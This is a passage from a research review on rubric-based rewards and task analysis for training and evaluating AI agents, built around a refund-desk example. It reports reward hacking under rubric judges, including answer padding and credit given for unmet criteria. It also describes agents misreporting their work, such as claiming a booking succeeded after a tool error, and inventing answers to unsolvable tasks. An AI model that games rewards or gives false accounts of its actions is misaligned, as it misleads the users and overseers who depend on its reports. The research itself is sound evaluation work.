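The four generic qualities were instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The specific checklists beat them by about 4 points on both IFEval and InFoBench, and were the only one of the four training signals to raise both scores. However, both benchmarks test whether a model satisfies explicit requirements, which is close to what a checklist rewards. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, training with another reward model, Skywork, beat training with checklists by a large margin. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Checklists seem better for detailed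 instructions, and a good learned reward model may be better when users mostly want a response they like.

### Specific requirements with general guidelines

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, combined generic and specific criteria to train models to plan research. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A copy of the model from before this training then graded each plan. It gave credit for a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, covering problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort.

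With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the share of requirements met from 12.0 to 29.7 percent. Training on the guidelines alone raised it to 20.9 percent, and training on the specific requirements alone raised it to 19.8 percent, each about half of the full gain. These gains were smaller partly because Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans using both the requirements and the guidelines, which put models trained on only one of them at a disadvantage.

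The study also includes human judgments, which are rare in this literature. For 100 research goals, machine learning experts compared plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time overall, but only 36 percent of the time on feasibility and 44 percent on how clear the plan was to carry out. One of the seven guidelines covered efficient use of money and effort, which is close to feasibility, but a criterion gives little protection if the grader can't tell when a plan violates it. During training, the grader's verdicts on efficiency became more favorable while Claude's became less favorable.

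### Credit for things the model did not do

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked whether rubric training goes wrong because judges misapply the rubric or because the rubric itself describes good work poorly. They tested for the first problem by comparing the training judge with a stronger panel of judges using the same rubric, and for the second by comparing strong judges' verdicts with and without the rubric.

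They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit:

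exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise under the weak judge, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

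These rates cover only new credits, not everything the judge accepted. They can also rise without any increase in exploitation. Late in training, a model has fewer real improvements left to make, so a constant number of mistaken credits makes up a larger share of the new ones. The reward curves are better evidence that something went wrong, because the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6.

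The researchers classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups. In 36 percent, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when only some were met, for example when an agent had to check both identity and purchase date but checked only the date. In 35 percent, the judge read something into the answer that wasn't there, as it did with the vague refusal in attempt B. In 29 percent, it accepted something related but different, such as the time limit for exchanges when the criterion required the time limit for refunds. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

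Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the model write an answer with the rubric provided, then compare the probability it assigns to that answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's reward gave no such warning because it was highest at or near the end of training.

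In this test, the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 on the medical questions when it could see the rubric, according to the panel. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The comparison is unfair because medical rubrics often contain the facts of a good answer, which nobody has in advance when a new patient asks a question. With a refund policy, however, the shop knows most of its criteria before any customer writes in, so it should try putting them in the agent's instructions before paying for training.

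### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. A panel of judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it did not. The panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

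| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers' explanation is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. In the medical rubrics they examined, 90.2 percent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good answer contains.

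Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, which added 13.4 points out of 100 under the scoring weights. The original model earned only 4.4 points from criteria on what to avoid, so the trained model could have lost all of those points and still gained 9 overall. The trained model's answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims.

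This is good evidence that a correctly applied rubric can favour worse answers, but the 78.4 percent probably overstates the problem. The judges without the rubric still used the generic criteria in the table. They also had instructions to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it describes in advance the fault expected of the trained model. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where these judges preferred the original model in 57 percent of the comparisons with a clear verdict.

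Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each configuration only once, and the models on their panel may share blind spots with the judges they check. They also note that they found only a correlation between inclusion criteria and worse answers, since they never trained on a rebalanced rubric. In the ProRubric experiment, simply regrouping the criteria helped, which suggests that weighting isn't the only cause.

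### Leaving out criteria at random

If a model exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn points at every step, one remedy is to vary the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. The method requires no extra judging.

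GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded answers to questions from other datasets. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
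| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have given a score about 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many noisy readings, but by far too little to explain the gap. Dropout is most useful when a developer has no reliable signal for when to stop training.

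Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Random dropping also works poorly when a rubric repeats a requirement. If two criteria both require the 14-day limit and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. They ran each condition once, so small differences between dropout rates may be due to chance.

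Dropout shouldn't, on average, teach a shop's agent to ignore an important rule half the time, because each criterion keeps its relative influence over many steps. But nobody has tested this for rules that an agent must never break. It would be easy to exempt those rules from dropout.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

Another approach is to correct criteria that the model has learned to satisfy superficially. Mahmoud and colleagues mention two earlier efforts from 2025. One derives criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses, because a rubric written beforehand can miss behaviors that appear only as the model changes. The other, DR Tulu, uses evolving rubrics to train models for long research tasks.

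In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) first tested how often judges give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the criteria it had accepted in the intact responses, and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, for 69.8 percent. In one of their examples, a rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave credit when the model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

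MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Training pauses at intervals while the method gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model keeps failing and clarifies ambiguous wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A new wording takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate responses and a further check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

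The accuracy gains on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, look large compared with ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric but smaller compared with other training algorithms.

| Model | GRPO, fixed rubric | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

A different algorithm therefore gave most of the improvement over GRPO without any change to the rubric. With one run per configuration, a lead of 0.2 or even 1.8 points is not convincing. An ablation gives somewhat better support for the rubric changes. Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard by 3.2 points, from 13.0 to about 9.9.

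Training a fresh Qwen3-4B on the finished rubric from the start barely helped. Fan and Yoon report that it scored 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the benefit came from matching the rubric to the model's errors as they changed. If so, a developer can't assume that a rubric revised during one training run will work better in the next.

### Penalties for known faults

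The most direct way to fix a rubric that covers too little of what to avoid is to add penalties, but the evidence for them is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, and training with and without these criteria gave the same HealthBench score, 37.2. The researchers suggest that the model was bad at predicting which mistakes mattered. This is plausible, because writing such criteria requires knowing how answers to a particular question usually go wrong.

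Penalties for faults that researchers had already seen seem more promising. Early in the checklist study, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit the context, and gave it the maximum weight. A similar fixed criterion also helped in the ProRubric experiment. Goel and colleagues' model kept writing longer plans, so they subtracted a full point from the reward of any plan over 750 words. That controlled the length, but the experts still found the trained model's plans more complicated than necessary.

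In mathematics, penalties can also catch faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer, which a check of the answer alone would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises spurious reasoning steps.

### From written answers to agents

All these experiments graded written responses, and Gunjal and colleagues leave tool use and other agent tasks to future work. Developers have started to use rubrics to check the work of software agents, but the closest evidence on training is still RUBAS, in which criteria written for tool use made agents much safer but slightly worse at ordinary tasks.

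Some of the judges' mistakes should be easier to avoid with agents because the trajectory records what the agent did. An agent may write "I have checked your order" without looking it up, and a judge that reads only the message may score the claim as true. A program can search the tool calls for the lookup. The survey also reports a study in which combining program-checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than either alone. The refund agent's shop could similarly use programs to check the lookup and the payment, and a judge only to score the explanation.

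A judge also has more to misread when grading an agent, because a long trajectory contains many statements and actions that resemble what a criterion requires. Nobody has measured whether judges are more or less likely to give unearned credit on long trajectories.

### What generic criteria add

Generic criteria are cheaper because one list serves every task, but the saving has shrunk now that models can write useful task-specific criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model as small as the one they were training, write rubrics without reference answers. The model trained on these rubrics scored 31.9 on HealthBench, compared with 23.9 when trained on only an overall score. Developers can therefore get useful task-specific criteria without paying experts for each question, though criteria based on good reference answers worked better.

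The co-scientist study suggests that specific criteria can teach habits that carry over to other tasks, as one might expect generic criteria to do. A model trained on medical research goals improved by 15 percent in relative terms on machine learning goals and by 17.5 percent on a mixture of other sciences. On that mixture, it did better than the model trained on those sciences. The reward also included the general guidelines, which may explain some of the improvement, and the study didn't test transfer without them.

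The strongest reason to keep generic criteria is that they can catch faults nobody listed. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, who had a few general qualities to consider but no rubric for each question, noticed padding and errors that the detailed rubrics had missed. Similarly, a shop's rubric for late refund requests may not cover an agent that repeats its apology five times, but a general relevance criterion would.

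But generic criteria are also easy to game. Yang and colleagues point out that a tidy bulleted list that satisfies "well-organized" on one question will satisfy it on every question, so training reinforces the trick everywhere. Late in training with all the criteria, their model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropping half the criteria improved scores most on criteria about substance, such as taking a patient's context into account.

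How generic criteria enter the reward may therefore matter as much as whether they are included. If a rubric adds points for clarity and organisation, an agent can earn them by following a template. Goel and colleagues instead gave credit for a specific requirement only when the plan also followed their guidelines, so a plan that was clear and well justified but met no requirement earned nothing. Under this scheme, the refund agent would get credit for correctly stating the 14-day limit only if it didn't hide the statement in unnecessary text, and it would get none for a message that was merely polite and relevant.

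## Deriving criteria from an analysis of the task

Most of the rubrics in those training experiments began with a person or a language model reading a question and listing what a good answer should contain. For a refund agent, the list would probably be "verifies the order, applies the policy, communicates clearly". These criteria are uncontroversial, but they leave out whatever makes the job hard. In a task analysis, someone works out what the task is for, what the worker has to decide along the way and where things tend to go wrong before listing any criteria. Engineers and psychologists developed the main methods decades ago to train plant operators and examine students, but little in them depends on the worker being human.

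### Goals first, then steps

Hierarchical task analysis dates from the 1960s, when its inventors used it to train people to control processes in steel and petrochemical plants. Stanton (2006) lists later uses in *Hierarchical task analysis*, ranging from interface design to predicting errors. Annett (2003), one of the inventors, explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* why the method starts from goals rather than actions. In a complex task, people reach the same goal by different routes, so a list of what they did can mislead anyone who doesn't know what each step was for. A goal is best written as a state of affairs. For example, "the customer has the money the policy allows, and no more" is a goal, while "process the refund" is an activity.

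The analyst then breaks the goal into subgoals, and breaks those down in turn. The unit of analysis is an *operation*, which has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. When a refund agent checks the time limit, the input is a confirmed order, the action is to compare two dates, and the feedback is a number of days. The operations under a goal should cover it completely without overlapping.

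A *plan* states the order of the operations. It may call for a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or several operations at once. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which the cashier prices an item by scanning it, weighing it, keying in a code or typing the price, depending on the item. A test that required a scan would fail a cashier who correctly weighed loose tomatoes.

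For the refund task, a first breakdown might be:

1. Know who is asking, and about which order.
2. Know what the policy allows for that order.
3. Pay what is owed, or nothing.
4. Make sure the customer knows the decision, the reason and any remaining options.
5. Leave a record that the next member of staff can rely on.

The plan is to do step 1 and then step 2. If money is owed, the agent pays it. Whether or not money is owed, the agent then goes on to steps 4 and 5. If the customer's account contradicts the shop's records and the agent can't settle the contradiction, it passes the case to staff.

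The analyst stops subdividing an operation when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably low. Suppose staff misjudge the time limit in 2 percent of requests, at a cost of $80 each, and forget to apologise in 10 percent, at a cost of perhaps 5 cents in goodwill. The expected losses are $1.60 and half a cent per request. If the shop accepts a loss of 10 cents, it analyses the apology no further but subdivides the time limit into questions such as whether the 14 days run from the order or the delivery, and what happens if the parcel came late.

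Analysts will often have to guess how likely each mistake is and how serious it would be, as Annett accepts. Even rough guesses help them focus on the serious mistakes. If a rubric gives a greeting the same weight as an eligibility check, the analyst has plainly skipped this step.

### Decisions that experts leave out

The five subgoals still don't describe how a good staff member handles a difficult case, and asking one may not help much. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports, citing earlier research, that medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70 percent of the critical decisions. They make most of these decisions without noticing. That figure comes from teaching medicine, so it may not apply to refunds, where the decisions are simpler and a written policy already covers many of them.

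Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts leave out when they describe their work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several: watching people work, having them think aloud, asking interview questions that prompt their memory, and reviewing critical incidents. Surgeons use similar interviews to build assessment tools. Following the guidance in *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers take experts through an operation step by step and ask for errors they have made or seen, examples of poor performance, and the step that matters most to the patient. To derive criteria for handling refunds, a shop could ask its staff about the last refund they regretted.

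Even careful questions sometimes fail. Annett recalls skilled operators who couldn't say what they relied on to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information at a time showed that they were unconsciously listening to the machinery, not looking at the product. A refund agent that handles only text may likewise lack a cue that staff depend on, such as a caller's tone of voice. A criterion can't supply that missing information, so the analyst has to find another way to reach the decision or send those cases to a person.

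Suppose interviews at the shop turn up three decisions that the written policy doesn't explain.

| Decision | What experienced staff look at | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request in time? | The carrier's delivery date | The agent counts from the order date |
| Does a threat of bad reviews change anything? | Only the policy | The agent pays to end the argument |
| Is the customer's account established? | Whether the records support it | The agent copies the claim into its notes as a fact |

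Because of the last mistake, the *τ-bench* agent that told staff a regular airline customer was a Gold member got full marks. Nobody had identified the transfer note as a place where the task could fail.

### What would count as evidence

Even when we know where a task can fail, we still have to work out which test cases would reveal the failure. Evidence-centred design, which researchers at Educational Testing Service developed in the late 1990s, addresses that problem. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) starts from three questions that the psychologist Samuel Messick asked in order: what knowledge or skill do we want to assess, what behaviour would reveal it, and what tasks would bring that behaviour out?

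They treat a test result as evidence in an argument. A result supports a claim about an ability only if there is a *warrant*, a reason to think that the observed behaviour indicates that ability. The same result may have other explanations, so the designer has to choose tasks that make them unlikely.

The shop's claim is that its agent applies the refund policy correctly, even under pressure. The threatening customer at day 35 looks like a good test of this, but an agent that refuses everybody would pass it. So would an agent that refuses anyone who is rude. Four cases separate these explanations:

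| Agent | Polite, day 10 | Threatening, day 10 | Polite, day 35 | Threatening, day 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Always refuses | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Gives in to threats | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Refuses rude customers | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

The last two agents both score 75 percent, but they have opposite faults and need opposite repairs. A shop that keeps only the average can't tell these faults apart, even though it designed the cases to distinguish them.

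The method also requires the designer to identify the other abilities a task demands. If the test customers write in slang, an agent may fail because it misunderstood them, not because it misapplied the policy. Mislevy and Riconscente say the designer should decide in advance whether to assume the agent has such an ability, measure it as well, or design the task so that it isn't needed.

In *The Essence of ECD*, Shute uses tennis to show how knowledge of a domain should shape the scoring. Experts say that footwork matters more than strokes or serving, because a player who reaches the ball late can't hit a good stroke. In her worked model, a player with strong strokes, a strong serve and poor footwork comes out between medium and low overall, whereas equal weights would have put that player well above average. The model still combines everything into one estimate, but it relates the parts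 using expert knowledge of tennis.

### The refund task, turned into criteria

Each point of failure can become one of three kinds of criterion. An *outcome check* examines the state of the world at the end, including what the customer now knows. A *procedural requirement* covers how the agent got there, and a *forbidden action* is something the agent must not do whatever the result. For the customer at day 35, the analysis gives:

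| Criterion | Kind | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| No money goes out | Outcome | Program reads the payment records |
| The customer knows that the shop has declined, and why | Outcome | Judge model reads the messages |
| The customer knows what else the policy offers | Outcome | Judge model reads the messages |
| The notes match what happened | Outcome | Judge model compares them with the trajectory |
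| The agent confirms the customer's identity before opening the order | Procedure | Program reads the tool calls |
| The agent doesn't promise a refund or an exception | Forbidden | Judge model reads the messages |
| The agent doesn't record an unconfirmed claim as a fact | Forbidden | Judge model reads the notes |
| The agent doesn't change the order's dates | Forbidden | Program compares the records |

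If the shop treats the third criterion as desirable and the other seven as essential, the third should add credit only when the other seven are met. The agent may vary anything the criteria don't cover. For example, it can find the order by email address or by number, explain itself in one message or three, apologise or not, and write "two weeks" instead of "14 days".

The criteria deliberately don't require the agent to look up the purchase date. An agent that never looks will refuse some customers at day 10 or pay some at day 35, so its results in the four cases will reveal the problem. Requiring the lookup would also fail an agent whose software had already supplied the date. The identity check is different because the shop owes it to the customer every time, even when the person asking turns out to be genuine. A step should probably be a requirement when skipping it wrongs somebody even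 if all ends well, or when the harm from skipping it is too rare or too serious to wait for in test results.

The day-35 conversation alone can't train the agent to look up the date, because only the other cases penalise skipping the lookup. A developer who wants a more direct signal could reward the lookup during training and drop that criterion from the final evaluation.

Some requirements also depend on others. For example, the notes can be accurate about a decision that the agent should never have reached. In an early example, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge and colleagues gave each software development task a list of requirements, some of which depended on others. The agent had to load a dataset, for instance, before it could train a model on it.

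Compare all this with the two criteria that a busy manager might write, "customer satisfied" and "request resolved".

| What the agent does at day 35 | Satisfied? | Resolved? | Derived criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, explains, offers what the policy allows | Probably not | Arguably | All met |
| Pays the refund to avoid bad reviews | Yes | Yes | Fails: money went out |
| Says a manager will "sort out the refund" | Yes, for now | Arguably | Fails: forbidden promise |
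| Declines and gives no reason | No | Arguably | Fails: customer doesn't know why |

The generic pair of criteria ranks the policy-breaking agent first, but customer satisfaction is still useful to measure. If one agent's correct refusals anger customers much more than another's, the shop would want to know, and nothing in the longer list measures that. Satisfaction works well as a separate figure, or as a way to choose between agents that already meet the essential criteria.

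### From a company's request to an automated test

A real company may begin with much less than the imaginary refund shop. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70 percent relied on developers who tested as a side task. The researchers worked with seven companies to turn their requirements into 94 automated tasks, in fields including recruitment, procurement and clinical trials.

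The process has four stages. First, the researchers find a partner company whose staff know the work and will share data. Second, they spend about a month finding out what the company needs. Staff demonstrate their work from start to finish, both sides agree on a part of it that can stand alone as a test, and experts supply or confirm the reference answers. Third, the company packages each task in a standard form, with instructions, input files, settings and a grading script. Finally, the researchers and the company run current agents on the tasks and revise the grading, usually three or four times.

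Most of the value of a task analysis comes from the second stage. A company that handled clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format. The meetings showed that the task required four kinds of reasoning in sequence: identifying the phases of the trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to the fields of a form, and checking the constraints. A test built from the original description might have checked little more than the file format. The method also found similar failures in procurement, where some problems had no solution because the constraints conflicted, and most agents invented a "best effort" answer instead of saying so.

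Lu and colleagues deliberately leave the instructions as vague as the company's own, with some rules unstated, because working out what a client means is part of the job. This conflicts with Dong and colleagues' advice that a test should check exactly what the task statement specifies, but both can be right. It is fair to grade an agent on an unstated rule if a competent professional would know it or could find it in the files. If only one manager knows the rule, a failure shows only that the agent had no way to learn it. The analyst can give the same package to a professional from another company to check whether they can work out the rule.

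Reference answers taken from real decisions have their own problems. In one recruitment task, an agent picks 6 of 24 candidates, and the grader compares its choices with the company's actual interview decisions. If the company also chose six, picking at random would score 25 percent on average. The best agent averaged only 39 percent over the recruitment tasks. Part of the shortfall may be criterion contamination, because the decisions reflect the recruiters' habits and prejudices as well as the candidates' merits. Nobody knows how well a second recruiter would have scored against the same decisions.

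The final score for a task is a weighted sum of its checks, so even after a month of careful work with experts, success on one check can offset failure on another. Lu and colleagues also concede that experts judge a piece of work as a whole, and that breaking that judgment into checkable parts always loses something.

OpenAI's GDPval avoids that loss by having graders judge each piece of work as a whole instead of scoring it on separate criteria. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and for the main results, others in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Graders can therefore mark down faults that nobody could have listed beforehand. However, every new comparison takes an expert's time, and a preference alone doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by having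 experienced staff compare pairs of refund conversations and explain what was wrong with the worse one. Any fault they name that no existing criterion covers could become a new criterion.

### Criteria learned from labelled examples

Even if experts can't explain their standards, a shop may have records of which conversations went well. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) present RubricForge, which derives criteria from trajectories with known results. They want a judge that can assess an agent when no program can check the outcome, for instance because testing a live payment system would require issuing a payment.

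RubricForge starts with a competent generic rubric, which a judge model uses to grade a few training trajectories. A language model then reviews the trajectories the judge got wrong, together with the correct labels, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence that would have led to the right verdict. RubricForge compares the new rubric with earlier ones on a separate set of trajectories and freezes the best one. The judge's parameters never change, so the only output is a page of text that people can read and correct.

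On *τ-bench*, with 85 trajectories for training and 26 for choosing between rubrics, the winner had five criteria:

- the agent successfully confirms who the user is;
- it retrieves and verifies the order;
- it fulfils the request under the policy, with the user's explicit confirmation;
- it calls its tools without errors;
- it communicates clearly.

Quinn and colleagues then tested it on 62 other trajectories, of which 52 were failures.

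| Judge's rubric | Failures wrongly passed (of 52) | Successes recognised (of 10) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 2 | 73% |
| Generic, plus four labelled examples | 17 | 3 | 61% |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 | 77% |
| None: fail everything | 0 | 0 | 84% |

The paper says that false passes fell by "about half", but they fell from 9 to 6, which is a third. The whole drop comes from three airline conversations. In one of them, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. The generic judge accepted this claim and passed the conversation. A task analysis should prevent this kind of mistake, but three cases are little evidence. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. There was no difference on the retail tasks, and almost none on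 WebShop, where the two judges wrongly passed 22 and 23 of 47 failures.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they put broken agents into service, whereas a false failure only leads to a retry. But a judge that fails everything has no false passes. The RubricForge judge passed eight trajectories, six of which had failed, so a shop couldn't rely on its approvals. These errors may well be due to the judge model, which is small (7 billion parameters), and the researchers didn't test the rubric with a stronger one.

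The five criteria also have faults that a person who knew the work would probably notice. Under the full text of the third criterion, any unfulfilled request indicates failure. A judge that reads this literally, without giving more weight to "under policy", would fail an agent that correctly declines the refund at day 35. The first criterion counts repeated failed attempts to confirm the customer's identity as a failure, though the customer may have mistyped an email address.

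Some of the criteria may be unnecessary. Removing any one of the criteria on identity, orders or communication changed none of the reported results, and removing the one on tool errors reduced false passes from 6 to 5. Only removing the criterion on fulfilling the request made the results worse, adding one false pass. However, the labels came from *τ-bench*'s comparison of databases, which can miss a skipped identity check. A rubric fitted to those labels can learn only the distinctions they record, so these results don't show that identity checks are unimportant.

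Other systems generate rubrics without labels. Language models wrote the checklists in RubricHub, the dataset used in the ProRubric experiment. A generated list can omit criteria or repeat them, and repetition gives one quality too much weight. If 4 of 10 equally weighted criteria describe a polite tone in different words, tone makes up 40 percent of the score. Merging those four into one would reduce tone's share to about 14 percent.

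Annett's rule that subgoals shouldn't overlap and should together cover the goal can be used to check such lists. The shop can take a model's draft, assign each criterion to one of the five subgoals, and look for subgoals with many criteria or none. RubricForge's list has no criteria for the fifth subgoal, the record left for staff. Drafting criteria with a model and checking them against a task analysis is probably the best use of automatic generation for now, since models produce plausible criteria cheaply but lack information about which refund decisions the department has regretted.

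### When the analysis misleads

Anyone who studies people at work risks recording their habits as requirements. For example, staff may read the order history before the policy because of how their screens are laid out, and a rubric that copied this sequence would penalise an agent for using a different order that works just as well. It helps to start from goals and to ask, for each procedural requirement, who would be wronged if the agent skipped it. Mislevy and Riconscente add that a task can show whether someone can choose a good strategy only if it allows more than one.

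This answer is incomplete because the list of goals may reflect how people divide up the work. Shops refer disputed cases to a supervisor partly because front-line staff have no time to investigate, but an agent might settle many of those cases in seconds. The analyst can't foresee every improvement of this kind, so it makes sense to have someone read a sample of trajectories that failed only a procedural requirement. If most of them served the customer well and harmed nobody, the requirement is wrong.

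Criteria can also fit only the cases analysed. Shute gives the example of Rafael Nadal, who won far more major titles on clay than on grass. An assessor who watched him only on clay might overrate his general ability, and one who watched him only on grass would underrate it. Likewise, an analysis based on late refund requests gives little guidance when a customer wants to return half of a bundle. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should, and to show the draft to the people who do the job. They often remember exceptions only when they see the task laid out. Both steps reduce the gaps, but the shop still needs one or two general criteria and a rule that the agent passes unfamiliar cases to staff.

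The standards also change. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their requirements during the study as agents improved. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so a company has to rerun the older agents under the new criteria to measure progress.

### What the work costs

A thorough analysis can take many experts and months of work. The framework for surgical assessment tools typically calls for more than 15 experts and three to six months for the cognitive task analysis alone. For AlphaEval, the month with each company produced an average of about 13 tasks, before the rounds of revision. Shute names cost as the main barrier to evidence-centred design and adds that the right level of detail is hard to find, because a coarse model gives vague evidence and a fine one takes too long to build.

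Mistakes at a refund desk are less serious than mistakes in an operating theatre, and whether a full task analysis is worth its cost depends on how many requests the desk handles. Suppose the analysis takes 60 staff hours at $50 an hour, or $3,000, and a wrongly paid refund costs $80. The analysis pays for itself once it prevents 38 wrong refunds. For a shop with 20,000 requests a year, that is fewer than one request in 500. A shop with 200 requests a year would need to prevent an error in almost a fifth of them, and should probably write a few criteria in an afternoon and have a person approve every payment.

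Whether the analysis is worth the effort also depends on how much of it can be reused. If the shop extends its refund window to 30 days, it has to change the dates in its test cases and the limit the judge checks, but the subgoals, the identity check and the forbidden promises stay the same. The same analysis would cover most of an exchange or a cancelled order. Little of it would help with an agent that writes product descriptions, for which a generic list of qualities may be enough.

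## Checking that task-level criteria measure the right thing

The shop's task analysis produced eight criteria for a late refund request, and the shop now needs to know whether they work. That involves four separate questions. Developers often report how well two graders agree, which answers only one of them.

| Question | How the shop could check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do graders agree with each other? | Two graders mark the same conversations | They may share a mistake |
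| Do they agree with experts? | Experienced staff mark them too | The criteria may leave something out |
| Do the criteria cover the task? | Staff look for faults that no criterion mentions | High scores may still not lead to better results |
| Does the score predict results in use? | Compare scores with later mistakes | The relation may change with a new agent |

For example, every judge model might accept "it's against our policy" as an explanation. The judges would agree perfectly with each other but disagree with staff, who wanted the agent to tell the customer about the 14-day limit. Or judges and staff might agree on all eight criteria, but none of the criteria would cover reply time, even if the agent took twenty minutes to reply.

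### Validity depends on the claim

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results. On the most widely held view, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a measurement, so a test isn't valid or invalid by itself. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

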